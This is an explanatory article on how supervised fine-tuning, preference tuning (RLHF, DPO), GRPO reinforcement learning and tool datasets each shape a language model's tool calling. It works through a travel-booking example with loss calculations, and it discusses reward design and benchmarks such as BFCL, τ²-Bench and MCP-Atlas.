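# How instruction tuning, preference tuning and tool datasets each shape a language model's use of external tools

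## What does a language model have to do to use an external tool?

Tool use, also called function calling, lets a language model work with other software, for example to look up a record, run a calculation or change an order. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and a program around the model carries it out and returns the result. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute the interest in tools to the limits of a model working alone, which has no current information, struggles with exact computation and cannot reliably act on outside systems.

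In 2022 and 2023, according to Hu and colleagues, developers mostly described the tools in the prompt and relied on what the model could already do, without extra training. Training on example calls soon followed. According to Lambert's *Tool Use & Function Calling*, Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translation system and a calendar, and Gorilla learned 1,645 programming interfaces. Since 2024 researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A present-day model has usually been through several of these kinds of training, so when it uses a tool well, it is not obvious which of them is responsible.

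### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a customer of a travel company writes "Please move my booking to 19 January". The company's assistant is a language model with three tools: one searches for bookings, one changes their dates, and one refunds them.

The prompt contains a schema for each of the three tools, placed before the customer's message. A schema gives the tool's name, purpose, and arguments with their types. The schema for the change tool would list two arguments, a booking number and a new date. Lambert prints a typical prompt, with the schemas in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) and an instruction above them not to guess argument values.

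The customer gave no booking number, so the model's first output is a call to the search tool, with the customer's account as the argument. The model writes this call as text, usually between special markers. The surrounding program detects the markers, runs the search and inserts the result into the same text, and the model continues writing from there.

Suppose the search returns one booking, number 4471, for 12 January 2027. The model then calls the change tool with 4471 and 2027-01-19 as arguments, taking the year from the search result because the customer never mentioned one. If the software returns a confirmation, the model finishes with an ordinary sentence telling the customer that the booking is now on the 19th. If the software returns an error because the 19th is full, the model has to look for nearby dates or ask the customer how to proceed. The full record of the task, from the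 first message to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

At its simplest, tool use is a loop, which *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) formalises for customer service. At each turn, the agent either calls a tool or sends a message, then receives data, an error or the user's reply. Many systems also have the model write some reasoning before it acts. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this version as a thought-action-observation loop, popularised by ReAct, an early prompting method.

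A wrong call to one of the three tools can do much more harm than a wrong call to another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) sort tools by the effect of a call. A search only reads data. Moving a calendar event, the closest match in their scheme to changing a date, writes something that a later call can correct. A refund moves money, and they class it as destructive, along with deletions and sent emails. They therefore propose that a model should read a record before altering it, and should propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. In real booking systems these categories can overlap, since a date change with a fee also moves money. The usual tool schema contains a name, description and arguments but no field for the effect, so the model has to infer the effect from the wording.

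### The separate skills

Even this short exchange draws on several skills, and a model can have some of them without the others.

| Skill | In the booking example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | Answering a question about change fees from the policy in the prompt, but calling a tool to move the booking | Intent understanding |
| Choosing the tool | Using the change tool, not a refund followed by a new purchase | Planning |
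| Filling in the arguments | Booking 4471, and 19 January 2027, not 2026 | Intent understanding |
| Ordering several calls | Searching first, because the change tool needs a booking number | Planning |
| Reading results and errors | Noticing that the 19th is full and trying something else | Planning |
| Asking the user | Finding two bookings and asking which one to move | Intent understanding |

Planning here means choosing and ordering several tool calls and revising them as results come in. Sang and colleagues define it more broadly, as breaking down any high-level goal into steps, with or without tools. Intent understanding means acting on what the user wants. It is not sharply distinct from planning. A model may wrongly call a refund tool because it planned badly or because it misread the customer, and the call looks the same either way.

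Models fail across the whole list. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 leading models on multi-step tasks and used an automated diagnosis to label about 6,900 failures. In 36.7% of them, the model mishandled the call itself by choosing the wrong tool, passing malformed arguments, making no call or not recovering from an error. The other 63.3% arose in the work around the calls, including stopping too early (18.7% of all failures), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining results incorrectly (12.0%).

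Individual models fail in very different ways. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed attempts, whereas 42.8% of the failures of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were early stops. Each failure gets only one primary label, even if it had several causes, so small differences between models probably mean little.

Similarly, a model can be good at acting on complete requests but bad at asking when something is missing. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared pairs of matching requests, one complete and one missing a necessary value or tool. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, attempted the requested change on 97.8% of the complete requests but held back on only 56.5% of the incomplete ones. If a customer had two bookings, a model like this would often move one without checking which the customer meant. GPT-5.4 was more cautious, acting on 83.4% of the complete requests and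 holding back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones.

### Training stages and model labels

Models acquire these skills over a sequence of training stages, each with its own loss function, which training minimises. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses. SFT on a broad mix of requests is called instruction tuning. SFT can also use a tool dataset, a collection of example tool calls or whole trajectories. Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of responses in which one is marked better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model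 on the pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage is often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks and a program checks whether the call or the outcome is correct.

The labels on released models do not follow these divisions, and a model labelled "Instruct" may have had more than instruction tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents, from start to finish, how the Allen Institute for AI developed a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Instruct had SFT on data that included examples made specifically for function calling, then DPO with preference pairs from multi-turn conversations, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its base model had already been trained on instruction data and reasoning traces, which the team deliberately included in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens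 that follows pretraining.

Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with a model marketed for function calling therefore could not show whether tool data does more than preference tuning. Both models have probably been trained with both, and they differ in size, pretraining text and much else. Unusually, Olmo 3's developers published the data and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from every stage, so other researchers can test the same model before and after preference tuning. Most developers release less. Qwen 3 32B, one of the models Ettinger and colleagues compare against, has no public base model, and the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not publish their training mixtures.

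More informative experiments start from one checkpoint and vary one thing. Kovalenko and Redchych, for instance, compared DPO with further SFT by starting both from the same fine-tuned model. That model was built from Qwen3-4B, which had already been through its developer's own post-training. This design therefore measures the last step's effect on an already post-trained model, which may differ from its effect on a base model.

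### What the main tests measure

In the simplest test, the model gets a request and some schemas, and a program compares its call with a reference call that the test's makers wrote. An "exact match" usually allows small differences. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), for example, normalises argument values before comparing them, and then counts an item as correct only if every required call is present with the right arguments. For tasks with several steps, the scorer can supply the correct history up to each step and check only the next call, as *Switchcraft* (2026) does for most of its data.

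This method isolates the choice of tool and the filling of arguments fairly well. It cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, because the model never has to continue from them. It also gives no credit for reaching the same result another way, such as finding the booking by email address when the reference call used the account.

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the most widely used test of this kind. BFCL compares calls by their syntax trees, meaning by function and arguments and not character by character, and it includes requests for which the right response is no call. The current version is V4. The package page of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which lists a release from March 2026, shows how the versions built up:

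- V1 has curated single-turn requests, now labelled "non-live". *STAR* (2026) cautions that models trained on public datasets may already have seen them.
- V2 adds "live" requests and functions that users contributed.
- V3 adds conversations over several turns.
- V4 adds web search, memory, and sensitivity to the format of the prompt.

The multi-turn part has 800 items in four equal categories. A scripted user sends fixed messages, and the model acts in a simulated environment such as a file system or a travel-booking service. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of that environment with the state that the reference calls produce. In one category a tool that the task needs is missing, and in another a value is missing. The model should ask for what is missing, but the scorer does not check whether it does.

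A single BFCL figure is therefore not very informative. The Granite model that *TOUMAII* (2026) uses as its baseline scores 87.0% on V4's non-live calls and 23.0% on its multi-turn conversations. Papers also report different parts of the test under the same name. *TOUMAII* leaves out web search because it depends on an external service, and *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* uses a sample of 309 single-turn items. In addition, the official software's summary columns count any category that a researcher did not run as zero.

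Tau2-Bench (τ²-Bench, by Barres and colleagues) comes closest to the booking example. A second language model plays the customer from a written scenario, while the model under test follows a company policy and uses tools that read and alter a database. The benchmark has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the airline domain as covering flight booking, cancellation and modification. In the telecom domain, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the model has to explain to the customer how to use them.

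Success depends mostly on the final state of the data. If the booking ends up on the 19th and nothing else has changed, the order of the searches does not matter. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) contrasts this with BFCL, where a turn that needs a call fails immediately if it has no readable one, whatever the model wrote to the user.

The simulated customers add noise. Barres and colleagues put the customers' error rate at 40% in retail (12% critical) and 16% in telecom (6% critical). The answer keys also had problems. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton page on the benchmark's first version, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

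The current version of Sierra's series is *𝜏³-Bench*, released on 18 March 2026. It corrects tasks in the three existing domains and adds voice conversations and a banking domain with 698 internal documents. Harbor's *tau3-bench* lists 375 tasks in the four text domains. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. Because of the corrections, τ² and τ³ scores are not strictly comparable, even in the airline domain.

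MCP-Atlas, which Bandi and colleagues used for their failure counts, tests models on longer tasks with real software. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 working servers, which offer 220 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The prompts don't name any tools. On average, a task gives the model about 15 tools and requires four of them, and 98.6% of tasks require tools from at least two servers.

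MCP-Atlas also grades the final answer without considering which tool calls the model made. A judge model checks the answer against a list of factual claims and gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The task passes if the average is at least 0.75. In an example from Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, a researcher wants the abstract of a paper on advertising and the details of the best campaign in the researcher's own records. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign. It satisfied two of the five claims, scored 0.4 and failed. The whole request comes in one prompt and no user is available to answer questions, so MCP-Atlas does not measure whether a model asks questions when it should.

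Scale AI changed the scoring in April 2026. It introduced a new judge, allowed retries after temporary tool errors, replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls, and re-scored every model on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% in the older findings and 69.8% in the re-scored table, a gap larger than many of the differences between neighbouring models. By October 2026 the highest score was 88.1%, from Muse Spark 1.1.

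## What does each kind of training reward a model for?

In the travel company example, the assistant has found booking 4471 and has to write the call that moves it. The customer asked for 19 January. The model gives some probability to that date and some to 20 January, so it may write either. Each method below uses different information to change those probabilities.

As a rough summary, Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a trained model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgment as scored by a program.

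In all of them, x stands for everything the model has read so far: the tool schemas, the customer's message and the search result. What the model writes next, here a tool call, is y. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y after reading x. Logarithms are natural.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, a person or a stronger model has already written the right call, and training makes each of its tokens more probable. The loss for one example is

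L = − Σₜ wₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the example and wₜ is a weight, usually 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for all others.

Suppose the day is a single token and the model gives the correct value, "19", a probability of 0.4. That token adds −log 0.4 = 0.92 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. The token's loss depends only on the probability of "19", so it is the same whether the model would otherwise have written 20, 12 or something the software rejects. These errors affect the customer very differently, since a rejected call does no damage and a call for the 20th goes through with the wrong date.

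In *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) object that this loss penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking a 3 for a 7. They add a term that gives near misses a smaller penalty. That suits clock reading and chart reading, two of the tasks they test. It helps less with a booking, because if both dates are wrong, the 20th is no more useful to the customer than the 28th.

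*AgentTune* (2026) instead gives tool calls a weight of 2 in the loss and keeps reasoning and final text at 1, because a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. The date token then adds 1.83 to the loss. But the brackets and the tool's name also get a weight of 2, so the loss still does not emphasize the date over the rest of the call.

The weights of 0 matter more, because a trajectory contains text from the customer, the software and the model, and the model only has to write its own part. Developers therefore "mask" the rest by giving it zero weight. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, for example, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compute the loss only on the assistant's turns.

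User messages and system prompts are masked mostly for efficiency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training on them wastes the learning signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Masking matters more for tool results, because without it the loss would fall as the model got better at predicting "booking 4471, 12 January 2027" before the software had returned it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, warns that this rewards memorising the database's contents. A model trained this way might also invent a booking record after its own search call if the surrounding program didn't stop it from generating more text.

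Text masked from the loss stays in the context. *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves tool results out of the loss but keeps them in the history on which later tokens depend, so the model learns to copy 4471 from a search result without learning to write search results.

Sometimes part of the model's own output needs to be masked too. *FaithEyes* (2026) trains models that process images by writing code, and some of its examples contain a wrong first call followed by a corrected one. It masks the first call because the model would otherwise learn to make the mistake. A booking example that moves the customer to the 20th and then corrects the date to the 19th would also need its first call masked.

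SFT has no way to mark one example as better than another. As *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out, SFT minimises the forward KL divergence between the source of the examples and the model, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the examples. If one example in twenty has the wrong date, the best-fitting model will get about one date in twenty wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar point to motivate preference tuning: a coding assistant should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write code as good programmers do, even if they are rare.

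### RLHF: a reward model and a penalty

For each comparison in RLHF, write y⁺ for the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other. The reward model r gives every response a score, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers y⁺) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training the reward model means minimising −log P over all the comparisons. When both calls have the same score, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the reward model learns to score the call for the 19th at 1.5 and the call for the 20th at 0.5, P rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

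Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt x. A reward model fitted this way can rank two calls, even when both are bad, but it has no natural score below which a call is wrong.

In the second step, developers train the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

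E is the average over responses that the model itself writes. π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from that copy. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the model's responses. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and because the language model may otherwise settle on a few high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

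The best solution to this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so the result depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model's odds of writing the call for the 19th rather than the 20th are 2:3, and the reward model scores the call for the 19th higher by 1. With β = 1, the odds rise to about 1.8:1. With β = 0.1, they rise to about 14,700:1. Real training moves the model toward this solution but stops well short of it.

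Preference tuning reinforces the reward model's mistakes as strongly as its correct judgments. If raters liked the friendly sentence that came with the mistaken booking call for the 20th and never checked the date, the reward model scores that response above the correct one, and training makes the error more likely. The reward model scores text without looking anything up in the booking system, so it can judge dates only as accurately as the comparisons it was trained on.

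### DPO: the same preferences without a reward model

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities: r(x, y) equals β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on x. That last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves

L = − log σ( β (h⁺ − h⁻) )

where h⁺ = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ), and h⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Each h is a log-ratio that records how far the model has raised or lowered the probability of that response since training began.

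In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose DPO for tool use because RLHF is slow, expensive and potentially unstable. Their x includes all earlier calls and results, so a pair can be two alternative next calls. In the booking example, the call for the 19th is y⁺ and the call for the 20th is y⁻.

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training moves h⁺ to +1 and h⁻ to −1. The right call is now 2.7 times as probable as before, and the wrong call is 0.37 times as probable. This large change in behaviour lowers the loss only slightly, to −log σ(0.2) = 0.598. The pair's weight in the update falls from 0.50 to 0.45, so the pair continues to change the model. If the model had moved the same amount in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.55.

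The loss depends only on the difference between h⁺ and h⁻, so it can fall while the right call becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −3 also give a loss of 0.598. Suppose the model originally wrote the response for the 19th in 20% of attempts and the one for the 20th in 30%.

| Log-ratios | Response for the 19th | Response for the 20th | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (start) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.693 |
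| +1 and −1 | 54% | 11% | 35% | 0.598 |
| −1 and −3 | 7% | 1% | 91% | 0.598 |

*DPO-Shift* (2025) argues that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response when the two are similar, as two calls that differ only in the day are. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies the same effect, known as likelihood displacement. It finds that the number of differing tokens is generally not a good predictor of the effect, and that similarity in the model's internal representations is a better one. It also observes that when only a few responses are correct, almost any displacement is catastrophic. That probably applies to many tool calls, since most alternative calls would be wrong.

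There is still a good argument for using similar pairs. Every token before the day is the same in both calls, so its contribution to h⁺ − h⁻ cancels and the loss concentrates on the date. *DCRM* (2025) hypothesizes that training works better when the desired difference makes up a large share of all the differences in a pair. If the preferred response had the right date but was also longer and friendlier, DPO could not separate the difference the rater cared about from the others. Developers who build pairs for tool calls have to weigh this benefit against the risk of displacement.

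### GRPO: comparing a model's attempts with one another

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two choose the 19th and receive 1, and six choose the 20th and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is 0.433, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) also uses groups of eight and this definition of the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, the advantages would be +1.62 and −0.54.

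*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) uses rewards of 0 and 1, so the advantages depend only on the fraction of attempts that succeed. Rarer successes get larger advantages, and a single success among eight attempts would get +2.65. If all eight attempts choose the 20th, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. SFT would still have corrected the mistake, because its example contains the right date.

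For each token in an attempt, GRPO then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1, and Liu sets ε to 0.2. In a successful attempt, the objective improves as a token becomes more probable, but only until it is 20% more probable than before. In a failed attempt, the gain stops once the token is 20% less probable. The KL term again penalises distance from a reference model, often very lightly. Laskar and colleagues give it a weight of 0.001.

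In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. An attempt that searches correctly and finds booking 4471 but then writes the 20th gets −0.58 on its search as well as on its date. *ToolSearcher* (2026) criticises this kind of uniform credit as inaccurate and noisy. Sampling a group of attempts partly corrects this. If all eight attempts make the same search, the two advantages of +1.73 and the six of −0.58 cancel there, and the net effect is on the date, where the attempts differ. In long tasks the attempts differ in many places, so the cancellation helps less.

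ReToolSQL also masks the database's replies, computing both ρ and the loss only on tokens the model generated. Otherwise, training would reward or penalize the model for text it didn't generate.

### Matching a reference call or checking the outcome

GRPO does not specify what the reward should measure. Most rewards for tool use either compare the model's call with a reference call or check what the attempt achieved.

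Laskar and colleagues compare the model's calls with the correct ones and give partial credit: 0.2 for a call the program can read, 0.3 for the right tool name and up to 0.5 for the arguments. They subtract 0.1 for each surplus call and reduce the argument score for each surplus argument. When the model should call no tool, it gets 1 for making no call and 0 for making any. Their code also has a stricter setting that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The table applies both versions to the booking task, alongside a reward based on the final state of the database.

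| What the model writes | Partial credit | Exact match | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move booking 4471 to 19 January | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Move booking 4471 to 20 January | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund booking 4471 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A call the program cannot read | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A search by email address, where the reference used the account | 0.50 | 0 | 1, if the task then succeeds |

In the partial-credit column, booking the wrong day oddly earns more than a harmless search that differs from the reference. The formula counts the pieces of a call that match the reference, and the wrong-day call has more of them.

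Partial credit helps most when the model rarely succeeds. Liu points out that a binary reward gives the same zero to a wrong tool and to a wrong argument. Suppose four attempts use the wrong tool and refund the booking, while four use the right tool but move the booking to the wrong date, the 20th. With an exact-match reward, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the four that used the right tool score higher.

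Partial credit can reinforce a wrong answer when a group contains different kinds of failure. Suppose two attempts are correct, four choose the 20th and two refund the booking. With partial credit the advantages are +1.11, +0.26 and −1.62, so the update reinforces the wrong date because it scores higher than a refund. Under exact matching, the four wrong-date attempts would get −0.58. If all the failures are alike, partial credit makes no difference. With two correct attempts and six that choose the 20th, dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 and −0.58, the same as under exact matching.

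Some reward designs try to account for the structure of a call. *ToolSample* (2025) uses an earlier scheme that adds separate scores for the tool names, argument names and argument values. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that adding scores can reward a wrong call, such as a refund call that has the right booking number. Their reward gives 0.4 for the tool name, 0.3 for the argument names only if the tool is right, and 0.3 for the values only if everything before them is right. The call for the 20th would earn 0.7, plus a small bonus for format. *ToolRLA* multiplies its scores for tool names, coverage of the required tools and arguments, so a zero for any of them makes the product zero.

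A final-state reward uses the kind of check that τ²-Bench uses for testing as a training signal. The model earns the reward for any sequence of actions that produces the right booking, so no reference calls are needed. However, the developer must have a working copy of the booking system that resets for each attempt, and the reward contains little information. Du and colleagues write that rewards in multi-turn tasks are often sparse and don't show which intermediate decisions led to success.

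If the task is to answer a question, the database stays the same, so the program has to check the answer instead. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to verify scientific claims, rewards the correct verdict. It also rewards a readable answer, reasonable length and few tool calls compared with other correct attempts in the group, and it penalises malformed calls. A reward for the verdict alone would be the same whether the model needed two calls or ten.

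Neither kind of check covers tone. In Liu's example from a system for financial advisers, an adviser asks whether a client has made any large recent redemptions. The model correctly reports a $500,000 redemption, then adds that the client might be losing confidence in the market and that the adviser should monitor the client's emotional state. The reply passes the automatic compliance rules, but compliance officers would reject it because nothing in the data supports the inference. Liu therefore uses DPO on pairs of replies that the officers have judged, to address wording problems that the rules miss.

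### Fixed examples and the model's own attempts

SFT trains a model on text that someone else wrote. RLHF and GRPO train it on responses that it generates during training. DPO falls between these because, in the original recipe, the responses in each preference pair come from the reference model. They resemble the trained model's own output at first, but the dataset stays fixed while the model changes.

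Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the comparison precise by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. The model samples a response and gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the example and 0 otherwise, and the update divides this reward by the probability of the response. On the date token, the model would write "19" in 40% of samples, each with a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the average weight over all samples is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. *Distill Where You Fail* describes the same update as off-policy learning (learning from another model's output, here the teacher's) with a constant advantage of 1.

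On this view, SFT gives no credit for a correct answer that differs from the example. Searching by email would score zero even though it is correct, the same score as wrongly issuing a refund. Du and colleagues similarly object that imitation can limit the model to one method when several would work.

Wu and colleagues worry more about the division by the token's probability. It gives a token with a probability of 0.01 a weight of 100, which they think makes the model overfit to rare examples. They therefore multiply each token's loss by the token's probability. This reduces the date token's contribution from 0.92 to 0.37, and that of a token with a probability of 0.01 from 4.6 to 0.05. They developed this method mainly on mathematics, where an unlikely token may just be an unusual phrase. In a tool call, it may be the name of an argument the model has never seen, which the example should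 teach, so it is unclear whether the method suits tool data.

The two approaches also expose the model to different situations. In a clean set of examples the date is always right, so the model never sees a confirmation for the wrong day. When it learns from its own attempts, it will sometimes book the 20th, read the confirmation and have a chance to fix the mistake. The repaired attempt would earn full marks under a final-state reward. Developers can add recoveries to a fixed dataset, as Liu does in about 5% of the SFT examples, but those show mistakes that someone chose to include.

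However, a model's own attempts contain only things it already does occasionally. If it never writes the 19th, no reward can make the 19th more likely. This is the main argument for showing it examples first.

The table below shows which qualities of a response affect each training signal. It assumes the plain form of each method, with no extra reward terms.

| Quality | SFT | Preference tuning (RLHF, DPO) | Reward for matching a call | Reward for the final state |
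|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes, token by token | Only if the compared responses differ in it | Yes | Indirectly, because an unreadable call changes nothing |
| Tool choice | Yes, but only the example's tool counts as right | If raters see the calls and judge them | Yes, against the reference | Only through its effect |
| Argument values | Yes, but all wrong values cost the same | If raters check them | Yes, against the reference | If they affect the result |
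| Order of calls | Copies the example's order | If raters compare whole trajectories or next steps | Only if the program compares order | Only if a wrong order makes the task fail |
| Task success | No | Only as far as raters can verify it | No, it assumes the reference call works | Yes |
| Tone | Copies the examples' tone | Yes | No | No |

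## How far does general instruction tuning take a model?

After instruction tuning, most models can write a valid call to a tool whose schema they have just read. The tuning helps much less with using the result or fixing a mistake after the call.

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues text. If the prompt contains three tool schemas and the message "Please move my booking to 19 January", a plausible continuation is a fourth schema or another customer's message. Many requests in instruction-tuning data include conditions, such as replying in a table or in under 100 words. From enough of these examples, a model learns to follow the conditions in a prompt. A tool schema is also such a condition, since it specifies the form a call must take.

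Most broad instruction data contains no tool results. A typical example ends when the model answers a person's request. It doesn't include a search that returns two bookings, or a date change that fails because the new date is full, so the model gets no practice in deciding what to do after results like these.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of several models on requests from BFCL, each with about four candidate functions, and counted how often the model wrote the right function's name. In the harder task in *TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025), the model read a request, API documentation and the user's standing preferences, such as a favourite airline, and had to write up to three complete calls. An exact match required every function, argument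 and value to be right.

| Model | Test | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Function name | 3% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Function name | 5% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Function name | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | Complete calls | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Complete calls | 9.7% | 32.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Complete calls | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Complete calls | 10.3% | 10.3% |

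The gains are very large for naming a function and much smaller for complete calls. Llama 2 did not improve. The instruction-tuned models in the second test still made basic errors, such as adding arguments, inventing functions, or writing "city" where the documentation said "location". Taktasheva and Dalton used one prompt for every model, so some of these scores are probably lower than they could be. In both tests, the tuned versions are the developers' released models, so instruction tuning may account for only part of the gains.

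Some base models write tool calls fairly well. The base version of Qwen 3 4B named the right function in 58% of cases, and in 80% when Wu and colleagues supplied the opening of the JSON answer. Supplying the opening didn't help the base version of Gemma 3 4B, so its problem was not just starting the JSON. If Qwen's developers trained the base model on instruction data, as Olmo 3's did, "base" means something different for Qwen and Gemma.

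It is unclear whether base models already represent which tool to use, with instruction tuning only enabling them to write it. Wu and colleagues tested this by averaging a model's internal state over example requests for each tool, then matching new requests to the nearest average. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, this method found the right tool 75% of the time, although the model wrote it only 3% of the time. But a small text encoder given the request and no list of tools reached 81%, so the internal state may reflect only what the request is about.

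Base models did better on an easier test with 15 invented tools, where the prompt already contained the start of the call. The base version of Gemma 3 4B named the right tool for 10 of 15 requests, and the tuned version for 14. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 13 right, and the tuned version got all 15.

### Agentic ability before post-training

Naming a function is a small part of most tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models on whole tasks, mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects. The model has to find the relevant files, edit them, run tests and submit a patch. A grader then checks whether the patch fixes the problem.

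Ordinary agent software is built for models that follow instructions, so the team presented each task as a document to continue, without changing the model's weights. Each step has a heading for the model's thinking, then a command between tags, then the command's output. The document opens with the first three steps of an attempt by a different, instruction-tuned model, which show the format without revealing the repair. A model that submits before editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, gets one written hint.

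The most informative experiment followed one model through pretraining. It was an internal mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Qin and colleagues ran each checkpoint eight times on all 500 tasks, which gave 4,000 trajectories per checkpoint. Training had five stages:

- Stage 1 was general pretraining, with a context of 8,000 tokens.
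- Stage 2 lowered the learning rate and used higher-quality data, including question-answering and instruction-following examples but no agent trajectories.
- Stage 3 introduced data resembling agent trajectories and extended the context to 32,000 tokens.
- Stages 4 and 5 continued with trajectory data and extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

From the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 2, the share of turns that the program could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. By then the model almost always used the interface correctly, but only 36.33% of attempts produced a patch that could be applied, and 10.15% resolved the task.

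Most of the improvement in task performance came in stage 3. Applicable patches rose to 63.88% and resolved tasks to 27.30%. The model edited source files on its own in 42.86% of attempts and ran tests in 65.64%, and it got stuck repeating commands much less often. Stages 4 and 5 together raised the resolution rate by only 3.35 points, to 30.65%.

Changes within a stage show a similar pattern. Over the last third of stage 2, the average on conventional benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 2.31 points, while the resolution rate rose by 0.73. Over the last third of stage 3, the conventional average rose by 0.09 points and the resolution rate by 4.35. The conventional benchmarks alone would not have shown most of what trajectory data added.

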